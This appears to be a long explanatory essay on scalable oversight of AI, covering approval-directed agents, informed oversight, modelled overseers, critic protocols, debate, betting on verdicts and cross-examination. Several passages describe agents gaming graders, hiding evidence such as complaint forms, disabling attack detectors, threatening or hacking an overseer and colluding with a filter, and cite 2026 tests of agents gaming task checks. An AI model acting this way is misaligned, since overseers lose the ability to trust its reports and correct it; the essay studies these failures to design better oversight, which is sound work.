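Active learning didn't help. Ye and Benton tried choosing the examples on which the proxy's grades varied most, and those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most, but neither method produced a better proxy than choosing examples at random. They tested this only for marking guides and worked examples, which can hold five or ten assessments, so careful selection might still help when the proxy trains on thousands.

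These savings are large, but they still leave the expert a lot of work, even for one narrow skill in one small model. The marking-guide method used about 3,000 assessments of stories, and a fiftyfold saving implies about 150,000 for the benchmark. At ten minutes per story, the benchmark would take a person 25,000 hours. The twentyfold saving would reduce this to 1,250 hours, and matching the full gain would take more than 8,000 hours.

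Reducing the expert's work by a factor of 20 is roughly equivalent to auditing one story in 20 during training, thousands of times the rate needed for a 1% overhead in the earlier example. This may be partly because the expert's scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points out of 100, which no predictor could anticipate. By Christiano's rule of thumb, that variation alone would mean reviewing about one story in 20 or 25. The rate falls once the model is in use, because the same 7,500 assessments spread over ten million stories come to fewer than one in a thousand.

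Saving the expert's time also took extra computing. In the tests with marking guides, the proxy graded each story six times and each research plan three times, and the researchers averaged the results. The savings with human experts could be quite different, because the experiments used a language model as the expert, covered only two tasks and ran each method only once or twice. A person's standards may drift during 1,250 hours of marking, for example, and a committee's members may disagree with one another more than a model's answers vary.

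### Cheaper copies, expensive people

Running a model is becoming much cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of performance may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. Other researchers found that the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3-fold on another.

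If computing prices fall tenfold a year, a tree of copies that costs $1,000 to run now will cost $10 in two years, but an hour of Hugh's time will cost about the same as before. Suppose the cost of an action in the earlier example falls from 1 to 0.1, while the human time for a review still costs 1,000. At an audit rate of one in 100,000, the expected cost per action falls from 1.01 to 0.11, but the overhead of review rises from 1% to 10% of the action's cost. To bring it back to 1%, Hugh would have to cut his reviews to about one action in a million. The overhead would rise less if the developer spent the savings on a more capable model, because each action would then cost more.

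Cheap copies can also do part of Hugh's work. Suppose he makes 500 calls to assistants during each review instead of 50, and this halves the time he needs. At the new prices and the original audit rate, the overhead drops from 10% to about 5.5%, because the extra calls cost much less than the time they save. This is worthwhile only if his ratings remain as good, and Shi and colleagues' results on raters with AI help give some reason to doubt that they would.

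## What is lost when plans must satisfy a modelled overseer?

However little effort reviews require, Arthur still gives up any plan that Hugh wouldn't rate highly. Christiano acknowledged this limit when he first described approval-directed agents. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the decision can be no better than the weaker of the two could make.

Suppose Arthur can calculate twelve chess moves ahead, while Hugh can follow only six. Arthur finds a queen sacrifice that wins on the tenth move. Hugh sees a lost queen and nothing in return, so he would rate the sacrifice 0.1 and a solid defensive move 0.7. Arthur chooses the move he predicts Hugh would rate highest, so he plays the defensive move and doesn't use his extra foresight. A weak Arthur also wastes Hugh's ability. If Hugh would see the point of a sacrifice but Arthur can't predict this, Arthur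 won't play it.

Christiano thought the design could still outperform Hugh. The rating is hypothetical, so Arthur can predict what Hugh would say after far more study than anyone would give to a real move. Hugh can also rate much smaller decisions, such as which line of play to examine next. He may not understand the sacrifice, but he can approve of examining checks and captures first, and of trusting a long search made of such steps. Billions of these steps could together produce better chess than Hugh plays.

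This works as long as Hugh can see why each step is sensible, but some actions work for reasons that nobody can state. Suppose Arthur has learned from records of 20,000 road repairs that a certain cheap patch lasts twice as long as usual on some streets. The pattern depends on a complicated mix of soil, shade, traffic and season. Hugh would rate the patch as nothing special based on what engineers know, so Arthur doesn't use it, although an agent that simply wanted durable roads would. People rely on this kind of knowledge too. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

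### Knowing what the agent knows

Christiano calls the problem of closing this gap "informed oversight". To judge an action well, the overseer must know everything the agent knows about whether the action is good, and seeing everything the agent sees is not enough. In Christiano's example, an agent defends a computer network and the overseer can watch every bit that crosses it. A harmless-looking sequence of bits might let an attacker in, and if only the agent understands this, the overseer's ratings can't discourage it.

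Amplification should supply the missing knowledge. In each round, Hugh can call the current model many times, so Hugh and the copies together should be able to work out more than the single model that learns from them. They could go through the 20,000 repair records themselves, for example. But training adjusts the agent's parameters until its actions turn out well, and the agent absorbs all sorts of regularities in the process. Hugh and the copies have to find the same regularities by asking and answering explicit questions, and Christiano thought it far from obvious how to guarantee that they would find them all.

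Wei Dai asked why the gap should be dangerous, since Hugh could give a low rating to anything he didn't understand and wait for a later, better-informed round. Christiano replied that Arthur might then have to become much more capable before using the patch. By then there would be more sophisticated actions that Hugh couldn't follow, so the overseen system would always lag behind. Dai also suggested having Arthur explain each proposal. Christiano objected that Hugh sometimes needs help to see why an action is bad, which an explanation in its favour won't give him. He added that an explanation may not reveal a pattern that the agent learned from a large amount of training data.

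Hugh could recover the lost capability by rewarding results he doesn't understand, but Arthur can then satisfy him by changing what Hugh sees. For example, Hugh could approve of the patch because the patched streets have held up well, whatever the reason. Arthur might then reduce reported potholes by making the complaints form harder to find. Similarly, Christiano's network agent earns a high reward when there is no sign of an attack, so it may disable the mechanisms that would have revealed one.

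| How Hugh rates an action | The patch that works for unknown reasons | The hidden complaints form |
|---|---|---|
| By whether he can see why it would mend roads | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| By whether complaints have fallen | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| By everything Arthur knows about it | Accepts it | Rejects it |

Hugh can't apply the rule in the top row strictly, because every action has some consequences he understands and others he doesn't. Christiano also conceded that reasoning like "things like this have worked before" is too useful to give up, and that it creates some risk of Hugh being fooled even when he rates actions before seeing their results. Dai pointed out that people run this risk without any AI. Someone with an unreliable attack detector might try several defences, find one that merely confuses the detector, and use it everywhere. This would take bad luck for a person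 trying a few defences, but an agent that searches thousands for whichever looks most effective could find a misleading one quite reliably.

### An overseer inside the planning

Steven Byrnes (2026) relates the loss of capability to whether the overseer is outside the system or modelled within it. When a person outside the system rates its results, the system can use ideas that the person has never heard of. An approval-directed agent uses a learned imitation of the person to evaluate each plan before acting, so it depends much more on what that person knows.

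This arrangement may remove the motive to deceive, because the current Hugh would reject a plan to brainwash him. Demski compares it to an agent that evaluates plans with its current scoring program, and so rejects a plan to rewrite that program to give higher scores.

Byrnes warns that the learned substitute may come to differ from the person, and that it can't judge ideas the person has never met. He imagines an AI that is trying to invent nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. Hugh, the overseer, doesn't know today what that means, so a faithful model of him can't determine whether the idea is a breakthrough or nonsense.

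One commenter replied that the AI must have built the concept from other ideas, which may be easier to understand. Developers could therefore reward the AI for explaining itself until the modelled Hugh could rerun the experiments. If Hugh can't understand any explanation, the idea may be pseudoscience, and he is right to reject it. This is a good answer for ideas that someone could teach step by step, but it doesn't work for the patch, which has no known explanation.

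The reply also requires the modelled Hugh to learn, and Byrnes argues that imitation can't reproduce continual learning, the lasting change in what a person knows and can do over months of work. A model trained on Hugh's answers learns to answer as he would with his current knowledge. To predict what he would say after a year of plasma physics, it would have to work out what he would have learned, which could require much of the same study. A tree of copies can pass on notes, but the earlier dispute about calculus showed that it's unclear how much expertise notes can convey. Byrnes concludes that systems built by iterated amplification would be too weak to play an important part in causing or preventing a catastrophe from superintelligent AI.

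The same commenter doubted this because GPT-5.4 Pro had by then probably solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematical problems. An argument that rules out iterated amplification might also have ruled out that result. The result is evidence against broad pessimism about what trained models can discover. It is weaker evidence about modelled overseers, because a mathematician can check a finished proof they couldn't have found themselves, but Hugh often has no comparable way to check a plan.

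Byrnes still thinks an overseer inside the planning can work, because something like it happens in people. Someone who takes pride in being honest usually admires a person who values honesty. He wants that person's praise but won't use a trick to get it, because he imagines the person being appalled. Some people act on such pride even when they are sure nobody will find out. The admired figure needn't understand the work. Byrnes mentions a string theorist guided by the imagined approval of a cartoon character. If an AI could work like this, the modelled overseer might judge its honesty and leave technical merit to some other test, which would sacrifice much less capability than having Hugh judge everything.

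A commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good. Byrnes had no answer. He said he was studying how brains do this in the hope of engineering something useful from it, and didn't yet have a plan for aligning AI.

### Searching for the grader's mistakes

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued more generally against agents that choose plans by how well a grader would rate them, including agents that aim at human approval. Turner argues that such an agent is in effect searching for the grader's mistakes, because a plan that fools the grader can score higher than any honest one. Demski's comparison doesn't remove this problem. The present Hugh would object to a plan to brainwash him later, but another plan might mislead the modelled Hugh during the evaluation itself, so that it never objects.

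Turner illustrates this with two versions of a boy whose mother wants him to work hard at school. One comes to care about working hard. The other cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard, which he predicts using his mental model of her. At first they behave alike. Then the second boy notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly raises her rating of any plan that involves being near the gym. If he became superintelligent, he might find that writing certain scribbles on a blackboard makes his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

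How much harm this does depends on how hard the agent searches. Suppose, for simplicity, that the quality of possible plans follows a bell curve and the modelled Hugh rates nearly all of them correctly, but one plan in a million is worthless and gets the highest possible rating. Arthur will choose that plan if the search finds it.

| Plans considered | Best sound plan, in standard deviations above average | Chance of finding a plan that fools the model |
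|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 63% |
| 100,000,000 | 5.7 | Almost certain |

Going from 10,000 plans to a million improves the best sound plan by about a quarter, but makes Arthur about 63 times as likely to choose a worthless one. A cautious developer would stop early and accept weaker plans. The real numbers are unknown, and misleading plans may be much rarer or more common than one in a million.

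Turner considers several possible solutions. Statisticians call a mild form of this problem the optimiser's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate is probably overestimated. The usual remedy is to discount very high estimates according to how unreliable they are. But this requires knowing how the grader goes wrong, and a wide enough search will also find the flaws in the correction.

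Iterated amplification relies on another remedy, strengthening the grader along with the agent. Its defenders can argue that judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Turner replies that this advantage disappears when the proposer knows how the grader works and targets its weak points. He thinks that even if amplified humans spent 5,000 years considering a plan, some sequence of actions would impair their thinking and make them give it a huge score. That example assumes a search through every possible plan, which no real agent can carry out. A real agent has to find the sequence, and Hugh and his assistants may notice the trick first if they are more capable than the agent. One participant in the discussion of informed oversight thought the arrangement looked very unsafe when the agent was much more powerful than its overseer, and was unsure what would happen with the more powerful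 overseer that amplification is meant to provide.

A developer could also make the agent search less hard. One way is quantilising, which means choosing at random from the best-rated 1% of some ordinary set of plans instead of taking the best. If one in a million of the ordinary plans fools the model, at most one in 10,000 of the top 1% can. On the same bell curve, the chosen plan would be 2.7 standard deviations above average, compared with 4.9 for the best of a million. Turner asks which plans should count as ordinary and where to put the cut-off. In iterated amplification, the plans that Hugh and his assistants would propose are a natural choice for the ordinary set, although they leave out anything that nobody on the team would think of.

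Turner limits his objection to agents that aim for a high rating, so it doesn't apply to every use of ratings in training. A developer might use Hugh's ratings to train an agent that cares about good roads, as the first boy cares about working hard. But that agent would have a goal of its own, so the developer would lose Christiano's reasons for preferring Arthur. Turner also accepts that ordinary choices among a few options do little harm. Someone who compares three research projects in a bad mood may pick the wrong one, but is unlikely to pick a disastrous one. An Arthur who considers a few dozen familiar repairs is similarly unlikely to choose a disastrous one.

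Current models sometimes exploit the way people score them. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes late-2026 tests in which the security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents gamed the check on a task instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, and models from several other developers were above 10%. Even at 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities to cheat would have a 55% chance of doing so at least once. Tests of known loopholes may also miss subtler behaviour. A November 2026 review, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, calls the same model very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended.

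### How well do models stand in for experts?

A modelled overseer has to judge roughly as the person would, even when no agent is looking for its mistakes. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can do this for proposals in AI safety research, where no quick check can show which proposal is better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Scores from researchers outside that discussion agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time,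 and the other models were all too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its question, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

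A consistent bias is a bigger problem for Arthur than random error, because an agent seeking high ratings can learn to exploit it. If this judge stood in for Hugh, Arthur would get high ratings by writing proposals that echoed the question, whether or not the research was worth doing.

Baig and colleagues also showed the models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences, which is closer to modelling particular overseers. The examples helped only some models. The models' written reasons often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a given researcher tended to like. Only Fable 5 improved consistently with more thinking, from 48% accuracy at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, so better judgement from that model takes more computing.

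The researchers' judgements weren't very consistent either. Before discussion, they agreed with one another 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement reached 68% for strongly confident judgements after discussion, and 77% on the final set of pairs, most of which compared proposals written for different questions. In the forum comments on *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models couldn't. One of the researchers behind the benchmark agreed that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader estimated that each researcher had spent only about ten minutes on a proposal. A predictor trained on Hugh's quick first impressions of such work might therefore learn mostly noise, so Hugh would need to spend longer on each of the few cases he reviews.

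Strong general ability didn't guarantee good judgement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so these results can't rank the models reliably. Baig and colleagues think future models could match the researchers, citing Fable 5's better score on pairs from different questions.

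Models do much better when experiments can correct them. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments, a separate agent ran them and reported the results, and the model decided what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' scores with about 43% as much computing for experiments (with a wide uncertainty range of 23% to 87%) and at roughly a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The model didn't have to be certain beforehand which experiments were good, because it could learn from the results which ones had been worth running.

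Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a similar result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, which used public benchmarks to judge ideas. AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas. If the agents had needed a researcher's approval before testing each idea, some of their best methods might never have been tested.

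The evidence is mixed on whether models can choose what to study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The result was nearly the reverse, with the models matching the researchers' broad directions but falling far behind on concrete approaches. Resemblance to later publications is an imperfect measure of research quality, though, because a proposal could score badly for being ahead of the field.

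Arthur could regain some of the lost capability in the road repairs by trying the unexplained patch on a few streets and measuring how long it lasts. Hugh would only have to approve of the trial, which is easier than judging the patch. He would still have to choose a measure that Arthur couldn't manipulate, and inspecting the streets would be better than counting complaints. If a plan's effects take many years to appear or can't be undone, Arthur can't run such a trial, so Hugh has to judge the plan from the arguments alone.

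## How can arguments for and against save the overseer's time?

When Hugh has to judge a plan from arguments alone, finding the arguments can take longer than weighing them. Christiano proposed having a second AI look for them, rewarded for finding faults in the first AI's proposals. Hugh then spends time only on the actions that the second AI disputes.

### A proposer and a critic

The protocol uses two learners, A and B. A proposes actions, B may challenge them, and Hugh settles the challenges. The procedure in Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a web version of Christiano's proposal, has six steps:

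1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases the system takes it at once.
2. In the other 1%, B sees the proposal and decides whether to challenge it. If B lets it pass, the system takes the action and B scores 0.
3. If B challenges, the system calls Hugh.
4. Hugh starts as many further agents of the same kind as he needs, to look for faults in the proposal and weigh them up.
5. Hugh gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the proposal, and gives B +1 or −1 depending on whether the challenge was appropriate.
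6. The system drops the proposal and asks A for another.

The scores give B a reason to challenge selectively. If Hugh upholds a challenge with probability p, B's expected score for making it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is better than the 0 for staying silent only when p is above one half. Suppose A makes 100,000 decisions about road repairs, and B sees 1,000 of them and challenges 50. Hugh hears only those 50 cases, whereas he would have to hear all 1,000 if he reviewed decisions at random at the same rate. A gets a score only after a challenge, so it learns to propose actions that would survive one.

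The agents that help Hugh in step 4 are more cautious because B sees all their actions instead of 1%, but B's challenges to those actions can add many hearings. If Hugh uses m of their actions in each hearing and B challenges a fraction q of them, the number of hearings grows by a factor of 1/(1 − mq), as in the chains of reviews described earlier. When B challenges one action in 20, using 10 actions per hearing doubles the number of hearings, and using 20 means that they never end. If A improves and B has less to challenge, Hugh can use more help in each hearing.

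Christiano named three conditions for success: the AI must explain its choices nearly as well as it makes them, Hugh and his helpers must be able to evaluate those explanations, and A must not be able to find bad actions that withstand criticism. The first condition is already hard to meet with today's methods. It is much easier to train a drone on how well it flies than to get it to explain why a particular motor movement was right.

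B can help with the third condition by exposing an attempt to deceive Hugh. But B can't help if the proposal contains a threat that frightens Hugh into approving, or attacks his computer so that it registers approval before B can object. In an earlier version of the protocol, a slightly weaker AI filtered everything that A and B wrote. Christiano removed this step after realising that A and B might implicitly communicate with the filter, so using a weaker AI guaranteed nothing.

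### Choosing between two options

The critic can also propose a better action, and Hugh can mark A's proposal down if the alternative is good. Christiano later reduced the scheme to this comparison. In Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, he explains that ratings are hard to give because they depend on what else the system could have done. Ratings also have to be sensitive enough to reward small improvements, yet consistent from day to day. If Hugh's rating for the same repair varies between 0.57 and 0.67, that variation hides an improvement worth 0.01. He can more easily look at two repairs together and say which is better.

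Let C(a, a′) be Hugh's comparison of two actions, a number from −1 to 1 that is positive when a is better. Swapping the actions changes its sign. The system draws two actions, Hugh compares them, and training makes the one he prefers more likely. One learner can supply both actions, so the developer no longer needs a separate critic.

If Hugh's comparisons come from consistent ratings, with C(a, a′) = V(a) − V(a′), training favours the action with the highest rating V. But his comparisons can also be circular. Suppose Hugh is choosing how to make a junction safer. He prefers a roundabout to traffic lights by 0.2, traffic lights to a footbridge by 0.4, and a footbridge to a roundabout by 0.6. If the system always proposed roundabouts, footbridges would win the comparisons and become more common. Traffic lights would then start to win, followed by roundabouts again.

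Only one mixture leaves nothing to gain from a change. The system proposes a roundabout a third of the time, traffic lights half the time and a footbridge a sixth of the time. Against this mixture, every option breaks even:

Roundabout: 0.2 × 1/2 − 0.6 × 1/6 = 0

Traffic lights: 0.4 × 1/6 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 0

Footbridge: 0.6 × 1/3 − 0.4 × 1/2 = 0

The mixture is the minimax equilibrium of a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. At this equilibrium, each player does as well as possible against the opponent's best reply. Training keeps moving towards whatever currently wins, so it can settle only at a mixture that nothing beats. Training might cycle for ever, but Christiano claims that if it does settle, no alternative reliably outperforms the actions the system proposes. He considers that good enough for most purposes.

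Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) developed a similar idea into a training algorithm in which the model competes against itself. They call the solution a Minimax Winner, a term from social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences. They proved that the method can handle circular preferences, and it needs no reward model.

Comparisons make judging easier for Hugh, but he still has to understand both options. If neither bridge plan makes sense to him, he needs someone to show him which details matter.

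### Following the branch in dispute

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AIs argue in front of a judge. Both see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but neither debater has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. After training, the system can answer without a debate, so the judge's time is needed mainly during training.

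In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or all the other places. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has given up defending Alaska. The debate continues until one side sees no way to change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure about Bali before hearing about the passport.

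Bob's failure to answer a point is evidence for that point only if he would have answered it had he been able to. Debate therefore depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test for each kind of question.

Debate came out of an attempt to understand amplification, and the two methods explore the same tree of questions. In the earlier bridge example, amplification took ten calls to answer questions about the beams, the flood and the budget. In a debate, Alice would recommend approving the plan and Bob would say that the deck would flood. Alice would have to dispute either the height of the worst flood or the height of the deck, and Hugh would look up that one figure. He wouldn't hear about the beams or the budget, because nobody disputed them. In the tree of 1,111,111 calls, a debate would follow one path of seven questions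 from top to bottom.

| | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the sub-questions | The overseer, or a model trained to imitate the overseer | An opponent looking for a mistake |
| Which branches the system examines | All of them | The one in dispute |
| What the training signal covers | Each answer | The debate as a whole |

Debate can therefore work when no person would have thought of the right sub-question. It also handles long lists of options better than amplification does. If Hugh can compare any two holiday destinations, a debate about 1,000 of them takes two statements: Alice names one, and Bob names a better one if he can. Amplification would need about ten levels of pairwise comparisons to find the best. Irving and colleagues add that amplification could gain the same advantage if the model that asks the sub-questions were trained to expose inconsistencies in the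 answers.

Debates stay short because a debater can win by refuting any one of the opponent's points. Ordinary debating competitions penalise speakers who ignore the other points, but if both sides had to answer everything here, the judge would have to hear every branch of the argument. Letting one refutation decide the debate suits arguments in which every step is essential. When a case rests on several weak pieces of evidence, refuting one of them proves little, so the debaters have to say how confident they are in each point. An opponent can then attack a weak point only if it was overstated.

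Even short debates would take too much human time if a person judged every one. Irving and colleagues propose training a model on some human verdicts and letting it judge most debates, which is another use of a modelled overseer. They expect this model to need less data than the debaters because judging should be easier than debating. Developers can check the model by comparing its verdicts with a person's on the same debates.

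### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues also proved that a debate between perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, the moderate-memory class from the discussion of weak HCH, even if the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time and so can solve only problems in the class P on its own. The number of statements in the debate may grow polynomially with the question's length.

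The result builds up one statement at a time. With no statements, the judge can answer only questions within its own power. With one statement, it can check a solution that it couldn't have found, such as a completed sudoku. With two, Alice wins only if she can say something to which Bob has no good reply. Each further statement adds another layer:

There is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

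Here q is the question, the x's are the statements, and H is the judge's program, which returns 1 if Alice wins. The formula has the same form as asking whether the first player can force a win in a board game. A novice can't answer that question for Go, but can follow the rules and count the score after two perfect players finish a game.

A debate about counting prime numbers shows how the judge's work stays small. Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are 98 below 512 and 75 above. Bob knows there are only 97 below 512, so he challenges that half. Alice then claims 54 primes below 256 and 44 from 256 to 511, and Bob challenges the upper part, which has 43. After ten splits they reach a single number, say 511, which Alice has to call prime. The judge checks it and finds it is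 7 × 73. For a range up to 2¹⁰⁰, which contains about 10³⁰ numbers, the judge would need only 100 additions and one test of whether a number is prime.

But Bob has to know the correct count for every range. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the PSPACE result requires Bob to work out which of Alice's sub-claims are false, which can take far more computing than making the claims. The proof avoids this difficulty by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. It also assumes that they play perfectly and that the judge applies a fixed program without mistakes.

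Chance events are another problem. In a debate about how a random process will turn out, Alice could choose a slightly convenient outcome at every step, and Bob couldn't refute her by pointing to one bad step. For example, no single toss in a run of twenty heads looks suspicious, although the whole run has a probability of less than one in a million. Irving and colleagues call their results analogies, and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The PSPACE result does show that debaters can establish more than the judge could work out alone, which makes it plausible that a busy overseer could supervise very difficult work.

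### Betting on the verdict

Many disagreements aren't worth even a short hearing. Christiano separately proposes that the two sides bet on what the judge would conclude, and that the judge listen only if their odds are far enough apart to cover the time this takes. They bet with attention points, each worth, say, one minute of the judge's time. A debater who runs out of points can't make any more claims.

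Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about whether a road patch will last five years. Each can buy tickets that pay 1 point if Hugh would side with them after a hearing. If Alice will pay 0.7 for her ticket and Bob 0.3 for his, the prices add to 1. Hugh can then treat 70% as the chance that he would agree with Alice, without hearing either of them.

Now suppose both sides will pay 0.6 points per ticket. For each pair of tickets, Hugh collects 1.2 points, pays 1 to the winner and keeps 0.2, whichever way he decides. A 10-minute hearing costs him 10 points, so he needs to sell each side 10/0.2 = 50 tickets. Alice and Bob pay 30 points each. The winner gets 50 back, for a gain of 20, the loser loses 30, and Hugh keeps 10 to cover the hearing.

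If the two prices are p and q and the hearing takes t minutes, the number of points at stake has to be at least

t / (p + q − 1).

| Price each side will pay | Hugh's profit per pair of tickets | Points at stake for a 10-minute hearing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 500 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 11 |

A slight disagreement therefore reaches Hugh only if both sides are willing to risk a lot on it. At very low stakes, a debater might overpay for a chance to persuade him, so Christiano has the stakes rise until either the odds agree or Hugh's profit covers the hearing. The debaters also have a reason to settle, because at prices of 0.6 they lose 10 points between them by going to Hugh. They would do better to spend 4 points on an expert's opinion or on asking Hugh one key question, if that made their odds agree.

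The same method works inside an argument. If Alice sums up a study in one sentence, Bob can offer a different summary, and they can bet on which one Hugh would find more helpful. Christiano's example is a dispute over the number of trees in North America. If Alice lies about the total, she also has to lie about Canada, the United States or Mexico, then about part of that country, and eventually about a single hill. Bob can bet against her at every stage, so she has little reason to lie. Hugh interprets each claim as he would have understood it at the beginning, so a debater can't win by giving a word an unexpected technical meaning.

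Large bets would make the result depend too much on luck. If an argument contains N comparable claims, Christiano suggests staking no more than 1/√N of the total pool on any one of them. With a pool of 1,000 points and 100 claims, the limit is 100 points per claim. If every bet were a fair coin toss for 100 points, wins and losses would partly cancel, and the result would typically swing by 100 × √100 = 1,000 points. That is the whole pool, so stakes below the limit would be safer.

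At the limit, 10,000 points are at stake across the 100 claims, ten times the pool. Hugh's 1,000 minutes can therefore support claims that might have taken him 10,000 minutes to hear. When each claim rests on smaller claims that the debaters settle in the same way, the saving can multiply at every level.

The odds are a prediction of Hugh's verdict by two parties with opposite interests, so they serve the same purpose as a modelled overseer. But the odds don't correct Hugh's mistakes. If Bob knows that the patch will fail but expects Hugh to believe Alice's misleading charts, Bob won't pay 0.6 for a ticket, and the odds will settle in Alice's favour. Christiano also left open how Hugh should estimate the length of a hearing. If Hugh expects a hearing to take 10 minutes and it takes 30, the stake should have been 150 points instead of 50.

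### How little can the judge read?

The time a judge spends on a hearing also depends on how much of the argument the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured this by counting the bits, or yes-or-no entries, that the judge looks up in the question and the debate.

Their method is cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of her calculation, and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow from the steps before it. The judge reads only that step. If each of the s steps combines two earlier results by a simple rule, the judge reads the number of the step Bob chose, which takes log₂ s bits, then Alice's result and the two inputs. The total is

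log₂ s + 3.

A calculation of a million steps needs 23 bits, and one of a trillion steps needs 43.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the same approach works for every question in the PSPACE result. After Alice and Bob debate, Alice writes out how the judge would evaluate the debate, and Bob points to an error in that evaluation. The number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put it at around 20 for a question a million bits long. If the answer can depend on any bit of the question, no method can use fewer than about 20. The actual number may be somewhat higher. For example, if evaluating the debate in full took a trillion steps, the formula would again give 43. Letting the judge choose at random what to read would save at most a few bits.

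These proofs also assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The judge's rule for checking a step has to be explicit, and Alice may have to write an enormous transcript. A single yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a study supports a conclusion, could take Hugh an hour. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how such human judgements would affect the total, and whether debates between real language models would show the same savings.

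Li and colleagues designed a protocol for arguments made of human judgements. In their example, Alice defends a statistical assumption by saying that most of the relevant published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support it. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of exposing her, without knowing which papers she misreported.

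If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single false claim could change the majority, and Bob's chance of picking it drops to one in 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity by ρ (rho), defined so that Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim whenever the main claim is false. ρ is about 4 in the earlier example and exactly 50 in this one.

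The debate then moves to the sub-claim Bob picked, which Alice has to defend in the same way. After d levels, the judge checks a single claim at the bottom. If Alice's original answer was false, the chance of catching her in one run is at least

1/ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance of catching her in one run is 1/64. About 190 runs, each needing one human judgement, would give a 95% chance of catching her at least once. Checking every claim in a tree with 99 branches at each point would take 970,299 judgements.

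The saving disappears when every sub-claim is essential. If a bridge is safe only when all ten of its checks hold, one false answer is enough to hide the danger, so ρ is 10. With three levels of such checks, Bob would need about 3,000 runs for the same 95% confidence, but the tree has only 1,000 claims at the bottom, so Hugh might as well check them all. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this growth if it treats human judgement as a black box, which means it can ask for judgements but can't use how people reach them. To do better, researchers would need to know something about the structure of the judgements.

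### Checking one AI by rewinding it

All these debates rely on one side arguing for the truth, but two copies of the same model might share a mistake or collude. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for an honest opponent by using a developer's ability to save an AI's state and restore it later.

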